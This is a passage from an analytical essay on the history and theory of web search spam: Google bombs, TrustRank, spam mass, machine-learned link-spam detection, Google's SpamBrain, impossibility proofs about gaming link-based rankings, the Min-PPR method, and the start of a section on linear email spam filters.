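Even an unpaid link from a reputable site may not be a recommendation. In November 2010 the New York Times reported on DecorMyEyes, an online glasses shop whose owner abused customers and boasted that their complaints raised his position in Google. Kun repeats this explanation, but Google disputed it. According to Google's *Being bad to your customers is bad for business* (2010), links from complaint sites, many of which used nofollow, did not really explain the shop's ranking. Some of its most reputable links came from news organisations, including the Times and Bloomberg, which had reported neutrally on a lawsuit.

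Within days, Google introduced a change that demoted the shop and hundreds of other merchants it judged to be extremely bad for customers. It had considered counting hostile remarks as negative votes, but decided against it because that wouldn't have helped with a neutral news report and might have hidden pages about elected officials and controversial ideas.

### How a Google bomb works

The Penney links were numerous, and their clickable words were phrases that shoppers search for. Google's engine associates the text of a link with the page it leads to, a feature already present in its 1998 design. Pranksters had been exploiting this for years. *A quick word about Googlebombs* (Moulton and Carattini, 2007) defines a Google bomb as a prank in which people try to make somebody else's site rank for an obscure or meaningless search.

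Tatum (2005), in *Deconstructing Google bombs*, traces the name to an April 2001 online article by Adam Mathes, who had noticed that repeated links with the words "internet rockstar" had associated the phrase with a friend's website. The most famous bomb followed in the autumn of 2003. Dick Gephardt, a Democrat running for president, had called George W. Bush a "miserable failure", and left-wing bloggers began linking those words to Bush's official biography on the White House site. The biography soon became Google's first result for the phrase. David Mikkelson of the fact-checking site Snopes pointed out that the phrase appeared nowhere in the biography.

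The organiser was George Johnston, a computer programmer in Washington state. In a press article of January 2004, reposted under the heading *re interne politics*, he said the job had taken about six weeks and he was surprised how easy it was. According to Network Computing's *Google Won't Remove "Failure" Link To Bush*, about 30 sites were involved in late 2003. Other bombs needed as few as 25 links.

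In their 2005 AIRWeb paper, Adalı, Liu and Magdon-Ismail describe search as two steps, which explains how so few links could be enough. The engine first collects the pages that match the search words, either in their own text or in the text of links pointing to them. It then ranks these pages, using PageRank among other factors. Hardly any pages were about "miserable failure", so the competition was weak. The bloggers' links added the White House biography to the collection, and the many links it already had from respectable sites were enough to rank it first.

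Tatum's count of the links fits this account. In 2005 he found 2,690 links to the biography, or about 1,000 after removing repeated domain names. Of these, 43 per cent came from government sites and were legitimate. Another 43 per cent came from blogs and personal pages, most of which were taking part in a bomb. The government sites unintentionally supplied much of the authority behind the biography's ranking for the bloggers' phrase.

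Results for common words are usually hard to manipulate this way because good pages already compete for them, but there are exceptions. In 2004 an anti-Semitic website was Google's first result for "Jew". Google declined to remove it, and bloggers displaced it in about a month by linking the word to the Wikipedia article.

### Why the PageRank equation was not the weak point

Google bombs depended on links, as PageRank does, but they probably changed their targets' PageRank very little. Adalı and colleagues analysed the bombs as attacks on PageRank, and were puzzled that a handful of pages could be so effective in an index of about 8 billion. For a rough estimate of the effect on PageRank, suppose that the biography scored 10,000 times the average page, and that 30 bloggers with average scores each linked to it from a page with ten links. Together they would add 30 × 0.85/10 = 2.55 times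 the average, less than 0.03 per cent of the biography's existing score. If every blog scored 100 times the average, the gain would still be under 3 per cent.

PageRank also gives each page one score, whatever the search. If the bombers had raised the biography's PageRank enough to matter, the page should have climbed for every search it matched. They changed its position only for the few words they had put in their links.

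Some rival search engines also returned the biography. ClickZ's *Google's (and Inktomi's) Miserable Failure* reported that Inktomi, which had its own ranking software, returned it for the phrase, while Teoma did not. Search Engine Watch's *Variation on a Theme* found the page in first place for the single word "failure" at Google, Yahoo and Gigablast, and in eighth place at MSN. Ask Jeeves, which used Teoma's technology, left it out of the top ten for "failure" but included it for "miserable failure". The comparison rules out a fault peculiar to Google's equation, but it cannot completely separate the two ingredients, because these engines may have used link scores resembling PageRank.

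PageRank still contributed to the result, because a page with less standing would have been harder to push to the top. The fault was in how the engine combined PageRank with link text. Government sites had linked to the biography because it was the official page about the president, and their links didn't mention failure. The engine let the standing from those links help the page rank for words that other people had chosen. Using either kind of evidence was reasonable on its own, since link text often describes a page better than the page describes itself. Brin and Page could have known everything about PageRank and still have missed the problem, because it arose in the system that used PageRank.

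In the market for links, the designers misjudged people's incentives, and a better understanding of the software would not have helped. The mechanism behind Google bombs was entirely inside Google's own software, so its engineers could in principle have found the weakness. To do so, they would have had to study the complete path from a search to its results, not just prove something about one component.

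### The repair of 2007

At first Google left the bombs alone. Mikkelson quotes a Google representative as saying, "We just reflect the opinion on the Web". After users complained of political bias, Mayer (2005) explained in *Googlebombing 'failure'* that computer programs produced the ranking and that Google was reluctant to alter results by hand.

Google changed its mind in January 2007, as Goo (2007) reported in the Washington Post article *Google Moves to Disarm Search 'Bombs'*. Moulton and Carattini wrote that the bombs had not been a high priority because fewer than a hundred were well known, but that more and more people took the results for Google's own opinion. Google responded with a program that would work in many languages. Afterwards, a search for "miserable failure" led to a BBC story about Google bombing, and the White House page dropped out of the top 100, according to The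 New York Sun's *Google Updates Search Tactics, Says No More 'Google Bombs'*. Yahoo still listed the president first for the same search.

Two years later, in January 2009, the bomb worked again. The White House had replaced Bush's biography with Barack Obama's, and the new page inherited the old links. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush administration hands off 'failure' Google bombs to Obama* (2009) reported that the page was Google's top result for "failure". Cutts explained in *Detecting Googlebombs* that Google's fix had two parts. One program ran all the time and suppressed known bombs. The other looked for bombs, but it had to process Google's entire index of the web, so Google had run it only five or six times in 2008. The December run had missed "failure". Google ran the program again after the press covered the Obama result, and this time it caught the bomb. A reader replied that "failure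 in the white house" still brought up the president's page.

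## TrustRank and spam detection: how well the repairs worked

Anyone who understands the PageRank equation can see a remedy for link farms, which is to change the reset distribution so that the surfer jumps only to pages spammers don't control. Page and his colleagues raised this possibility in 1998, and Eiron and colleagues tried it with two trusted sites. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) worked out how to choose the trusted pages and measured the effect on a commercial search engine's index.

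### How TrustRank works

TrustRank relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones, because people who make good pages have little reason to link to spam. Spam pages, however, often link to good ones, so a page can gain trust from the pages that link to it, but not by linking to good pages.

The method has three steps:

1. A computer reverses every link and calculates PageRank on the result. A page scores highly in this calculation, called inverse PageRank, if a surfer could reach many other pages from it, so trust placed there would spread widely.
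2. A person inspects the highest-scoring candidates and keeps the good ones as seeds.
3. The computer calculates PageRank again, with the links pointing the right way and every jump landing on a seed.

The last step uses the ordinary PageRank equation, t = cT't + (1 − c)r. Here t is the list of trust scores, and r gives each of the s seeds a probability of 1/s and every other page zero. A search engine can compute these scores with minor changes to its existing PageRank software.

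The parts of the equation now have a different justification. Trust falls by 15 per cent with each link because a page far from the seeds is less certain to be good. A page's trust is divided among its links because people often take less care over each link when a page has many, as Gyöngyi and colleagues argued.

"Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" illustrates the method on a web of seven pages, where pages 1 to 4 are good, pages 5 to 7 are bad, and good page 4 links to bad page 5. With pages 2 and 4 as seeds, page 2 gets the highest trust score, 0.18. But bad page 5 gets 0.13, slightly more than the 0.12 of good page 3. Good page 1 gets zero because no page links to it.

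### The AltaVista experiment

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on the same 2003 AltaVista index of 31 million sites that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina later searched for link farms. The sites with the highest inverse PageRank included a lot of spam, so existing spam had distorted the first step before any search engine used the new formula. Some spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large hand-edited list of websites, which gave them an enormous number of outgoing links.

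The researchers took the top 25,000 sites and removed those that no major web directory listed, which left about 7,900. Gyöngyi inspected the first 1,250 of these and accepted 178. An accepted site had to be free of spam. It also had to be run by a clearly identifiable authority, such as a government body, university or company, because such sites were less likely to deteriorate.

For the comparison, the researchers sorted all the sites by PageRank and cut the list into 20 groups, each holding 5 per cent of the total PageRank. The first group had 86 sites and the last had 5 million. They drew 50 sites at random from each group. Of these 1,000 sites, they could use 748, and 613 of those were good and 135 were spam. They then sorted all the sites by TrustRank into groups of the same sizes.

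Almost 20 per cent of the usable sample sites in the second PageRank group were spam, and the proportion peaked at 50 per cent in the ninth and tenth groups. The top five TrustRank groups contained almost no spam. TrustRank moved spam sites from the second PageRank group down seven groups on average, while good sites mostly kept their places.

The improvement was much smaller further down the list. The top ten TrustRank groups held 55 per cent of the good sites in the sample. Spam made up 14 per cent of the sample sites in those groups, compared with 18 per cent of the whole sample. By these figures, roughly 55 of the 135 spam sites were still in the top ten groups. TrustRank was good at keeping spam away from the very top of the list, which matters most to searchers, but it did not separate good sites from bad across the web.

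The result also depends on one person's judgement. Gyöngyi inspected both the candidates and the test sites, and the paper acknowledges the risk of bias. The sampling may also have made TrustRank look better than it was. A spam site with little PageRank but a lot of trust was very unlikely to be selected, because the sample included only 50 of the 5 million sites in the group with the lowest PageRank. The spammers in the 2003 index were trying to fool older ranking methods, so the experiment could not show how they would respond to TrustRank.

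### Links from trusted sites

More than a third of the AltaVista sites had no incoming links from other sites, so TrustRank scored them zero unless they were seeds. Gyöngyi and colleagues did not consider this a serious problem, since such sites rank low anyway.

Spammers who get links from good sites are harder to deal with. They can plant links on message boards or build what the paper calls a honey pot, a set of useful pages, such as a copy of the Unix documentation, with hidden links to spam. Honest people link to the useful pages, which pass trust on to the spam. Bought links have the same effect.

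TrustRank can even make such links more valuable. In the AltaVista experiment, each seed received 0.15/178 of the total score from jumps alone, about 26,000 times the average site's score. If a seed linked to 100 sites, each would get about 222 times the average from that one link. Under uniform PageRank, a spammer would need about 1,740 boosting sites to match that. Choosing seeds by inverse PageRank also favours sites that link widely, and by the researchers' own argument these sites may take the least care over each link. The researchers partly offset this by requiring seeds to have an identifiable authority.

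### Spam mass

A TrustRank score measures how much support a page has from trusted pages, but a low score could mean the page is either spam or obscure. Spam mass helps tell these apart by measuring how much of a page's PageRank comes from spam.

The calculation is possible because a page's ordinary PageRank is the average of the personalised PageRanks it gets when each page on the web in turn is the surfer's starting point. Its score is therefore a sum of contributions from individual pages, and its spam mass is the part contributed by spam pages.

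Nobody has a complete list of spam pages, so the exact figure is out of reach. As Becchetti, Castillo and colleagues (2007), in *Link Analysis for Web Spam Detection*, explain, analysts can instead estimate the part that comes from good pages. They calculate PageRank twice, once with jumps to all pages and once with jumps only to trusted pages. If p is a page's ordinary score, t is its trusted score and γ is a guess at the proportion of the web that is good, the estimated spam mass is

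p − γt

Suppose γ is 0.85 and two pages each have a PageRank 500 times the average. The first has a trusted score 20 times the average, so its spam mass is 500 − (0.85 × 20) = 483, or 97 per cent of its PageRank. The second has a trusted score 400 times the average, so its spam mass is 500 − (0.85 × 400) = 160, or 32 per cent. The first page is highly suspicious because hardly any of its high PageRank comes from trusted pages.

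Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina, Pedersen and Pavel Berkhin introduced spam mass in 2006 and used it to identify tens of thousands of cases of heavy link spamming in Yahoo's map of web hosts. The method needs no list of known spam, but it does need a trusted set that covers the good web fairly evenly. If no chain of links leads from the trusted set to an honest community, perhaps one in another language, every page in that community gets an estimated spam mass of 100 per cent. A spammer can cause the opposite error by buying a link from a trusted site, which raises the page's trusted score and makes it look cleaner.

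### SpamRank, a method without human judges

In *SpamRank* (AIRWeb 2005), Benczúr, Csalogány and colleagues tried to detect spam without a trusted set. They expected an honest page to have many minor supporters and a few important ones, in roughly the proportions found on the web as a whole. A farm's boosting pages tend to have similar scores, because copying important pages takes a lot of resources.

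Their program simulated about a thousand random walks from each page to find which pages that page supported. For every page with at least 1,000 supporters, it measured how far the supporters' PageRank scores departed from the expected pattern. It penalised the supporters of pages whose scores fit the pattern poorly, then ran personalised PageRank with the jumps going to the penalised pages. High scores in this run marked pages that drew support from suspicious sources.

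The researchers tested this on 31 million pages from the German .de domain, collected in April 2004. The highest-scoring pages included a lot of spam, but more than half of a sample from the top five groups was not spam. Most of these false alarms were forums, shop catalogues and document archives, whose software automatically links their pages densely to one another. The researchers argued that these pages deserved their high scores because their PageRank was artificially inflated too. That may be true of the links, but it would still be a mistake for a search engine to demote a useful forum because of its menus.

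Human judges also found the task hard. Their agreement on 100 pages was only 0.45, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One page looked like an innocent site for mobile phone logos and ringtones, but many of its incoming links were spam messages in guestbooks, which a judge could not have discovered from the page itself.

Benczúr and colleagues acknowledged that a spammer could design a farm to match the statistical pattern they used. They recommended combining many measurements, including some unrelated to links.

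### Learning from many link features

Becchetti and colleagues combined 163 measurements of the links around each host, such as the number of incoming links, PageRank, TrustRank, and the number of supporters at different distances. They trained a program on hosts that people had labelled "spam" or "normal", and it produced ten decision trees that voted on each new host. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, so a person can follow how it reaches each result.

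They tested it on two collections of .uk pages. The detection rate is the share of spam hosts it caught, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal hosts it wrongly marked as spam.

| Measurements used | 2002: detected | 2002: false alarms | 2006: detected | 2006: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link counts | 73.2% | 1.5% | 32.3% | 2.4% |
| Link counts and PageRank | 76.8% | 1.4% | 35.9% | 2.5% |
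| The same plus TrustRank | 78.6% | 1.4% | 53.9% | 3.7% |
| The same plus supporters, without TrustRank | 80.2% | 0.9% | 46.6% | 3.2% |
| All 163 measurements | 80.5% | 0.9% | 58.5% | 3.7% |

Even a false-alarm rate of 3.7 per cent produces many false alarms, because normal hosts greatly outnumber spam hosts. The labelled 2006 data contained 4,948 normal hosts and 674 spam hosts, so the full classifier would have marked about 394 spam hosts and 183 normal ones as spam, making nearly a third of its spam labels wrong.

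The fall in detection does not prove that spammers had learned to hide, because the two sets of hosts were labelled differently. One researcher labelled the 2002 hosts in about three days, looking for link farms. More than 20 volunteers labelled the 2006 hosts, usually with two judges for each, and they also counted other types of spam, such as pages stuffed with keywords. A program that examines only links will miss many of those. *Topical TrustRank* (2006) notes that no universal method can detect all kinds of spam at the same time. The links themselves also changed. In 2002 about 40 per cent of spam hosts had almost the same number of incoming links, a sign of mass production, but no such peak appeared in 2006.

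TrustRank was the most useful addition on the 2006 data, raising detection from 35.9 to 53.9 per cent but also producing more false alarms. This version relied on far more human labour than the original, which used 178 seeds. Its trusted set made up a third of all known hosts and came from the Open Directory, whose editors had already chosen them. Even so, Becchetti and colleagues had to remove 21 known spam hosts from the 2002 trusted set and 29 from the 2006 set.

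Becchetti and colleagues quote an earlier paper's argument that a search engine only has to catch enough spam to make it a bad investment. If each host had an independent 58.5 per cent chance of getting caught, a spammer would have to build, on average, about 2.4 hosts for each one that survived, or about 5.1 if the chance were 80.5 per cent. That multiplies the cost, but a spammer whose hosts cost a few dollars each may still make a profit.

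### Google's enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Google says in its current spam policies that it finds violations with automated systems and, as needed, human review. Its main automated system is SpamBrain, which uses machine learning. *Explaining SpamBrain* (Rijo, 2026) dates the system to 2018, although Google did not name it publicly until 2022. In December 2022, Google said SpamBrain could now detect both sites that buy links and sites used to pass them on.

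SpamBrain can cancel the value of a link instead of demoting the whole site that receives it, an approach Google had already adopted when it revised Penguin in 2016. In its guidance on spam updates, which are announced improvements to its detection systems, Google warns that a site that loses its ranking this way may not recover by removing the links, because the benefit they brought is already gone. Cancelling links also makes them a worse purchase, and because SpamBrain does it without notice, a buyer may keep paying for links that do nothing.

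Google says its systems find 40 billion spammy pages every day. In its report on 2022, the company said that SpamBrain had detected five times as many spam sites as in 2021, and that detection of link spam had increased 50-fold since an update in July 2021. It also said that 99 per cent of visits from its search results were free of spam.

These numbers, like the Penguin percentages, do not measure what proportion of link spam Google catches or how many innocent sites it harms. A count of detected spam can rise because the detector improves, because spammers produce more, or both. Becchetti and colleagues could calculate detection and false-alarm rates because they had hosts that people had labelled independently, but Google has published no comparable test.

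Google is still working to combat search spam. It released its second spam update of the year in June 2026 (Southern, 2026, *Google Begins Rolling Out The June 2026 Spam Update*), followed by two more in August and September (Schwartz, 2026, *Google August 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out* and *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out*). Schwartz warned that although these updates target only spam, other sites may suffer "collateral damage". In May, Google had also clarified that its spam policies apply to AI-generated answers in its search results (PPC Land, *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*).

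TrustRank left open the problem of pages that rank well because a respected site hosts them. A Google rule bars outside firms from exploiting a site's ranking in this way. Google's staff may penalise such pages in results shown outside the European Economic Area. Inside the area, Google may instead treat the pages as separate from the host and let them rank on their own merits, which removes the host's advantage without a further penalty.

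Outsiders know much less about how SpamBrain identifies spam. Google has never published its design, training data or thresholds. Internal documents that leaked in 2024, and that Google confirmed were authentic, list a SpamBrain score from 0 to 1 for each web document, along with data for hosts and domains. They do not explain how Google calculates or uses the scores, so they cannot show whether SpamBrain uses anything like TrustRank or spam mass. A Google spokesperson also warned against drawing conclusions from incomplete or outdated information.

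Pedro Dias, who used to work on Google's search quality team, said in April 2026 that sites the software cannot classify confidently go into a queue for human reviewers. According to Rijo, Dias said that reviewers are suspicious of sites that combine little effort with a strong intent to make money.

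## A proof that ranking without trusted pages can always be gamed

TrustRank needs people to choose trusted pages, which is slow and error-prone, so a formula that worked without trusted pages would be very useful. No such formula can resist spam if it uses only links. The proof is short and uses mathematics that was available in 1998, but it appeared only after researchers had tried other ways of analysing PageRank.

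### Five axioms that single out PageRank

Altman and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Ranking Systems*, looked for simple rules that pick out PageRank from all other ways of ranking pages by their links. They studied the version without jumps, on webs where a surfer can get from any page to any other by following links. They proved that a ranking method puts pages in PageRank order if and only if it obeys five rules, or axioms:

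- **Isomorphism.** The names of the pages make no difference.
- **Self edge.** If a page adds a link to itself, it moves ahead of any page it was tied with, stays ahead of those it already beat, and leaves the order of the others unchanged.
- **Vote by committee.** A page can link to a group of new pages that each link to its old targets, instead of linking to those targets directly, without changing the order of the existing pages.
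- **Collapsing.** If two pages have the same outgoing links and no page links to both, merging them does not change the order of the rest.
- **Proxy.** Suppose several equally ranked pages link only to one intermediary, which links to the same number of targets. Removing the intermediary and linking each supporter to a different target does not change the order of the rest.

To compare any two pages, the proof uses these rules to remove all the other original pages without changing which of the two ranks higher. In the small web that remains, the page with more loops back to itself ranks higher.

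The axioms completely describe PageRank's ordering, and one of them requires a form of self-promotion to work. In the three-page web where A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A, the scores without jumps are 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. If A adds a link to itself, the scores become 0.5, 0.167 and 0.333, so A now ranks above C instead of tying with it. Altman and Tennenholtz note that if pages may not link to themselves, a similar result holds when A instead creates a new page and the two link to each other, which is a link farm with one boosting page.

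The theorem does not show how much a spammer can gain this way, or at what cost. It also leaves out the jumps, which give a link farm its score. Without jumps, new pages have no score of their own to pass on, so the committee in the third axiom is harmless. Under uniform PageRank, each new committee member would add 0.15/N of score.

### Impossibility results about incentives

Two years later, in *Incentive Compatible Ranking Systems*, Altman and Tennenholtz (2007) asked what happens when page owners choose their links to improve their own positions. They call a ranking method incentive compatible if no owner can change their page's expected position by changing its outgoing links. They assume that moving up one place is worth the same anywhere in the ranking and that ties are broken at random.

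One of their results is that no method with a property called strong monotonicity can be incentive compatible. A method has this property if it ranks two pages equally when they have the same incoming links, and ranks one page above another when it has all the other's incoming links and at least one more. PageRank with jumps has this property, as do almost all practical methods.

The proof uses a web of only two pages. If neither links to the other, they tie. If the first links to the second, the second must rank higher, so the first page's owner can restore the tie by removing the link.

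Weaker requirements also conflict. Suppose a method ties all pages when there are no links, but does not tie them on every web. Altman and Tennenholtz considered three further conditions:

- A new link never hurts the page that receives it.
- A page ranks at least as high as another if it has all the other's incoming links.
- Adding a separate, unconnected web does not change the order within the original one.

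An incentive-compatible method can meet any one of these conditions, but no two of them together. More combinations become possible if pages need not tie when there are no links, but the paper's example is useless for search. It ranks pages alphabetically, except that if one particular page links to the next, the two pages after the linking page swap places. The method can't be gamed because page owners can't affect their own pages' positions.

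These results show that some owner can gain, but not how much. Altman and Tennenholtz (2006), in *Quantifying Incentive Compatibility of Ranking Systems*, measured the gain for a ring of tied pages, each linking to the next. If one owner redirects their page's only link to the page that links to it, the owner's page rises to second place. In a ring of 1,000 pages, this is an expected gain of 498.5 places, and any owner could make the same change. The page's score rises from the average to about 3.6 times the average, the same factor that a farm's target gains by linking back to its boosting pages. If the ranker counted incoming links instead, no owner in the ring could gain more than half a place.

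The attacker in these papers can change links but cannot create pages. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) let the attacker create new identities and proved that no symmetric method is safe from such sybil attacks. The computer scientist Jonathan Traupman explains that a method is symmetric if relabelling the pages leaves their scores unchanged. Uniform PageRank is symmetric, but personalised PageRank is not, because it treats one page as special.

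Anyone can game a symmetric ranking method by copying the web. Suppose your page ranks below a competitor's, and you build a copy of the entire web, including the competitor's page. A symmetric method must give the competitor's page and your copy of it the same score, so you now own a page that ties with your competitor's.

Cheng and Friedman set a very strict standard, since a method fails if anyone can improve their position at all. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, relaxed it and asked how much damage an attacker can do. Their analysis splits a page's PageRank into two parts:

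PageRank = 0.15 × p/(1 − q)

Here p is the probability that a surfer who has just jumped reaches the page before jumping again, and q is the probability that a surfer on the page returns to it before the next jump. The page's outgoing links affect only q, which a link farm's target page raises by linking back to its boosting pages.

Hopcroft and Sheldon proposed ranking pages by p alone, so that owners could not raise their own scores by changing their links. Owners could still raise their scores by adding new pages, because those pages attract jumps. If the surfer jumps to all pages equally, a spammer with enough pages can raise a target's p almost to 0.85 and push everyone else's towards zero. New pages bring no such benefit if every jump lands on a fixed set of trusted pages, so even this score needs trusted pages to stop sybil attacks.

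### Spam resistance as a price

Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense*, a revised version of their paper on spam resistance, treat ranking as a game between a spammer and a ranker. The spammer has three moves:

- create any number of new pages for free;
- change the outgoing links of any page the spammer owns, also for free;
- take over existing pages, by buying or hacking them, at a cost that varies from page to page.

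The spammer cannot take over pages in the trusted set. They know the ranking method and the cost of taking over each page, and want the highest possible total score for the pages they control. The ranker does not know which pages those are, but can choose the ranking method and which pages to guard most closely. Guarding a page makes it more expensive to take over.

Treating new pages as free is a reasonable simplification. Computing Reviews' *Adversarial Information Retrieval* points out that a spammer can spread the cost of one domain name over many host names, or avoid hosting costs by using free blog services.

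Spam resistance is the highest ratio of cost to reward that the ranker can force on the spammer:

spam resistance = (cost of the pages taken over) / (total score of the spammer's pages)

The scores of all pages add up to one, and so do the costs of taking over the untrusted pages. If a method has a spam resistance of 0.1, a spammer who takes over pages that account for 1 per cent of the total cost can get at most 10 per cent of the total score. If a spammer can get a score above zero without taking over any pages, the method has zero spam resistance.

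The costs describe how the ranker should divide its effort, for example by assigning someone to watch a particular page. They are not market prices. High spam resistance means that the ranker has a way to make spamming difficult, but it still has to guard the pages.

### The two-copies proof

The proof covers any ranker that receives a map of links, assigns scores that add up to one, and uses no trusted set. If the map consists of two identical webs, Left and Right, with no links between them, at least one must get half the total score or more. We will assume it is Left.

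Suppose that Right is the real web and that a spammer built Left from scratch. The map is the same, so the ranker gives the same scores. The spammer therefore gets at least half the total score without taking over any real page. If the ranker gives Right the larger share instead, the same argument works with the names swapped.

The proof does not depend on PageRank's equation, so it also applies to a ranker that uses a neural network, or to one that breaks ties alphabetically and is therefore not symmetric in Cheng and Friedman's sense. Better analysis of the links cannot distinguish the two cases, because their links are identical.

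The proof assumes that the ranker relies on links alone. A real search engine might also know which domains are older or which sites people visit. It could use this information to tell which web is real, but only if the spammer could not fake the information, which would then serve the same purpose as a trusted set.

A spammer can exploit uniform PageRank without copying the whole web. A closed link farm's share of the total score equals its share of all pages, so a spammer who creates nine pages for every honest one gets 90 per cent of the score. Even one new page gets a little score without any links from other pages, so uniform PageRank has zero spam resistance.

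Farach-Colton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about HITS, a rival method that Jon Kleinberg published in 1999. HITS gives a page a high "hub" score for linking to good pages and a high "authority" score for receiving links from good hubs. A spammer can easily create hubs by linking new pages to famous sites, then use them to promote other pages. According to a 2007 study cited in their paper, spam had made HITS unusable.

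A ranker can make spam completely unprofitable by giving all the score to trusted pages. Only such methods have unlimited spam resistance, but they cannot find a good page that nobody has checked yet. The ranker therefore needs some accuracy as well as resistance.

### What personalised PageRank gains and loses

Under personalised PageRank with a trusted starting page, or centre, new pages have no score on their own, so the spammer must take over an existing page that does. The spammer can then redirect that page's links to a closed group of their own pages. If the page has a score of x, the surfer enters the group at a rate of roughly x and stays until the next jump, which takes about 6.7 steps (1/0.15) on average. The spammer's total score is therefore at most about 6.7x.

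Farach-Colton and colleagues proved that this gives a spam resistance of at least 0.15 on every web, provided that the ranker guards each page in proportion to its personalised PageRank. The ranker must therefore guard pages close to the centre most carefully, even obscure ones.

The guarantee can hardly be improved. In a web of 1,001 pages that all link to one another, with one page as the trusted centre, at least one of the other 1,000 must account for at most 0.1 per cent of the total cost. A spammer who takes over that page and makes it link only to itself raises its score from 0.085 to 0.56 per cent of the total score, so spam resistance on this web cannot exceed about 0.18.

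This resistance makes the scores less accurate, and Farach-Colton and colleagues measure the inaccuracy as distortion. They compare each page's score with the one it would get if the surfer never jumped, using the web as it was before any spam. Distortion is the largest factor by which any page's score is too high or too low, ignoring pages for which both scores are negligible.

Personalised PageRank usually has high distortion because its centre always gets at least 15 per cent of the total score. If a million pages all link to one another, each should get one millionth, so the centre's score is at least 150,000 times too high. Uniform PageRank can also have high distortion, for example when an honest site owner replaces one link from page u to page v with thousands of two-step routes through minor pages. A surfer who never jumps would visit v about as often as before, but uniform jumps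 land on the minor pages and add to v's score.

Distortion measures how closely a method reproduces a reference score that is itself based on links, a proxy for quality. A method with low distortion can therefore still fail to put the best pages first.

### Taking the minimum over several centres

Farach-Colton and colleagues explain that a personalised ranking usually errs in a predictable way, with scores much too high at and near the centre but only slightly too low elsewhere. A ranking with a second centre, far from the first, has similarly inflated scores in a different place. Keeping the lower of the two scores for each page removes the inflation around both centres. The ranker then scales the results up so that they add up to one. The paper calls this method Min-PPR.

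The three-page web shows the effect on a small scale:

| Calculation | A | B | C | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jumps | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 | none |
| All jumps to A | 0.452 | 0.192 | 0.356 | factor of 1.13 |
| All jumps to C | 0.384 | 0.163 | 0.452 | factor of 1.22 |
| Lower score, scaled up | 0.426 | 0.181 | 0.394 | factor of 1.11 |

The result is a PageRank with the same jump probability and a different reset distribution. A page scores zero if there is even one centre from which it can't be reached, so new pages are still worthless on their own.

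Farach-Colton and colleagues proved that distortion can be close to one, the ideal value, if three conditions hold:

- The web mixes quickly, meaning that after a few steps, the surfer's position hardly depends on where the surfer started.
- The ranker chooses enough centres at random, with probabilities given by some version of PageRank. For a million pages, 15 centres bring the chance of a bad selection down to about one in a thousand.
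- The jump probability is very small.

The assumption of quick mixing holds for several standard mathematical models of web-like networks, but not all. The researchers also proved a version of the result that needs quick mixing only from the chosen centres.

The condition on jumps is harder to meet. Even if a web of a million pages mixed in a single step, the theorem would require a jump probability below about 0.00024, compared with the usual 0.15. The surfer would then follow more than 4,000 links, on average, between jumps. A spammer who trapped the surfer would keep them until the next jump, so making jumps rarer improves accuracy but weakens resistance to spam.

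With k centres, the method's proven spam resistance is the jump probability divided by 3k. For 15 centres and a jump probability of 0.00024, that is about five millionths. The guarantee would then not rule out a spammer capturing the entire score by taking over pages worth about five average ones. The real resistance may be much better than this worst-case limit, but the paper's claim of "high spam resistance" still seems overstated. The paper bases that claim on a comparison with personalised PageRank at the same tiny jump probability, where personalised PageRank's resistance is also very low.

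The method did better in an experiment at the usual jump probability, where the theorems do not apply. Farach-Colton and colleagues used a map of 114,529 .uk hosts, including 344 that volunteers had labelled as spam and 5,709 labelled as normal. They drew up to 30 centres at random from the normal hosts and repeated each test 50 times.

| Ranking | Spam hosts' share of total score | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
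| Uniform PageRank | 0.21% | 31,059 |
| Average over centres | 0.04% | 9,482 |
| Median over centres | 0.06% | 1,051 |
| Minimum over centres | 0.08% | 274 |

Three centres gave most of the benefit. Taking the minimum greatly reduced distortion, although the worst host's score was still wrong by a factor of 274. The minimum let through more spam than the average or the median, but much less than uniform PageRank.

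In another test, the researchers used three known spam hosts as the centres. The spam hosts' share rose only from 0.07 to 0.09 per cent, still less than half their share under uniform PageRank. This suggests that much of the improvement came from no longer giving every host a free score, rather than from choosing trustworthy centres. But the spammers had built these hosts before the experiment, so they had no chance to respond to it. A spammer who knew that spam hosts were serving as centres could link from them to new pages.

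The paper also states that Google used Min-PPR. Its only source for this is a private conversation with an early Google employee, so the claim is weak evidence about what the live search engine did.

### The 1998 forecast reconsidered

Page and his colleagues were partly right to call personalised PageRank "virtually immune" to commercial manipulation. The later theorem turns their informal argument into a guarantee that holds on every web. But the guarantee is much weaker than immunity, because a spammer who takes over a page can still raise its score more than sixfold. They also did not mention how badly a single starting page distorts the ranking.

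Their argument did not cover uniform PageRank, which has no spam resistance. The proof of this relies on only one fact, that anyone can create web pages, and the 1998 paper already contained it. But the paper did not define a precise attacker model, as cryptographers do when they claim that a cipher is secure. Without one, "immune" had no exact meaning, so nobody could prove or disprove the claim.

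The model assumes that spammers cannot control any trusted page, but this is not always true. Hackers break into reputable sites, owners sell them, and editors make mistakes, as the Open Directory's editors did.

The costs are also only relative. They add up to one, so the theorem can show that a spammer must pay at least a certain share of the total, but not whether the total is a thousand dollars or a billion. To predict whether spam will pay, a search engine still has to compare the real cost of taking over pages with the profit from a high position, both of which are missing from the 1998 paper.

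## Spam filters with readable weights that were still fooled

Page and Brin wrote the PageRank equation themselves, but a training procedure usually sets the numbers in an email spam filter from examples, as it does in modern AI models. The simplest of these filters are still readable. They consist of one number per word, so anyone who has the list can check by hand why a filter blocked a message. Spammers still learned to get past them by adding harmless words, which suggests that unreadability is not the main reason people can fool learned systems.

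### One weight per word

The filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold:

score = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn

Here n is the number of words in the filter's vocabulary, w1 is the weight of the first word, and x1 is 1 if the message contains that word and 0 if it doesn't. Computer scientists call such a filter linear, because each word adds the same amount whatever else the message contains.

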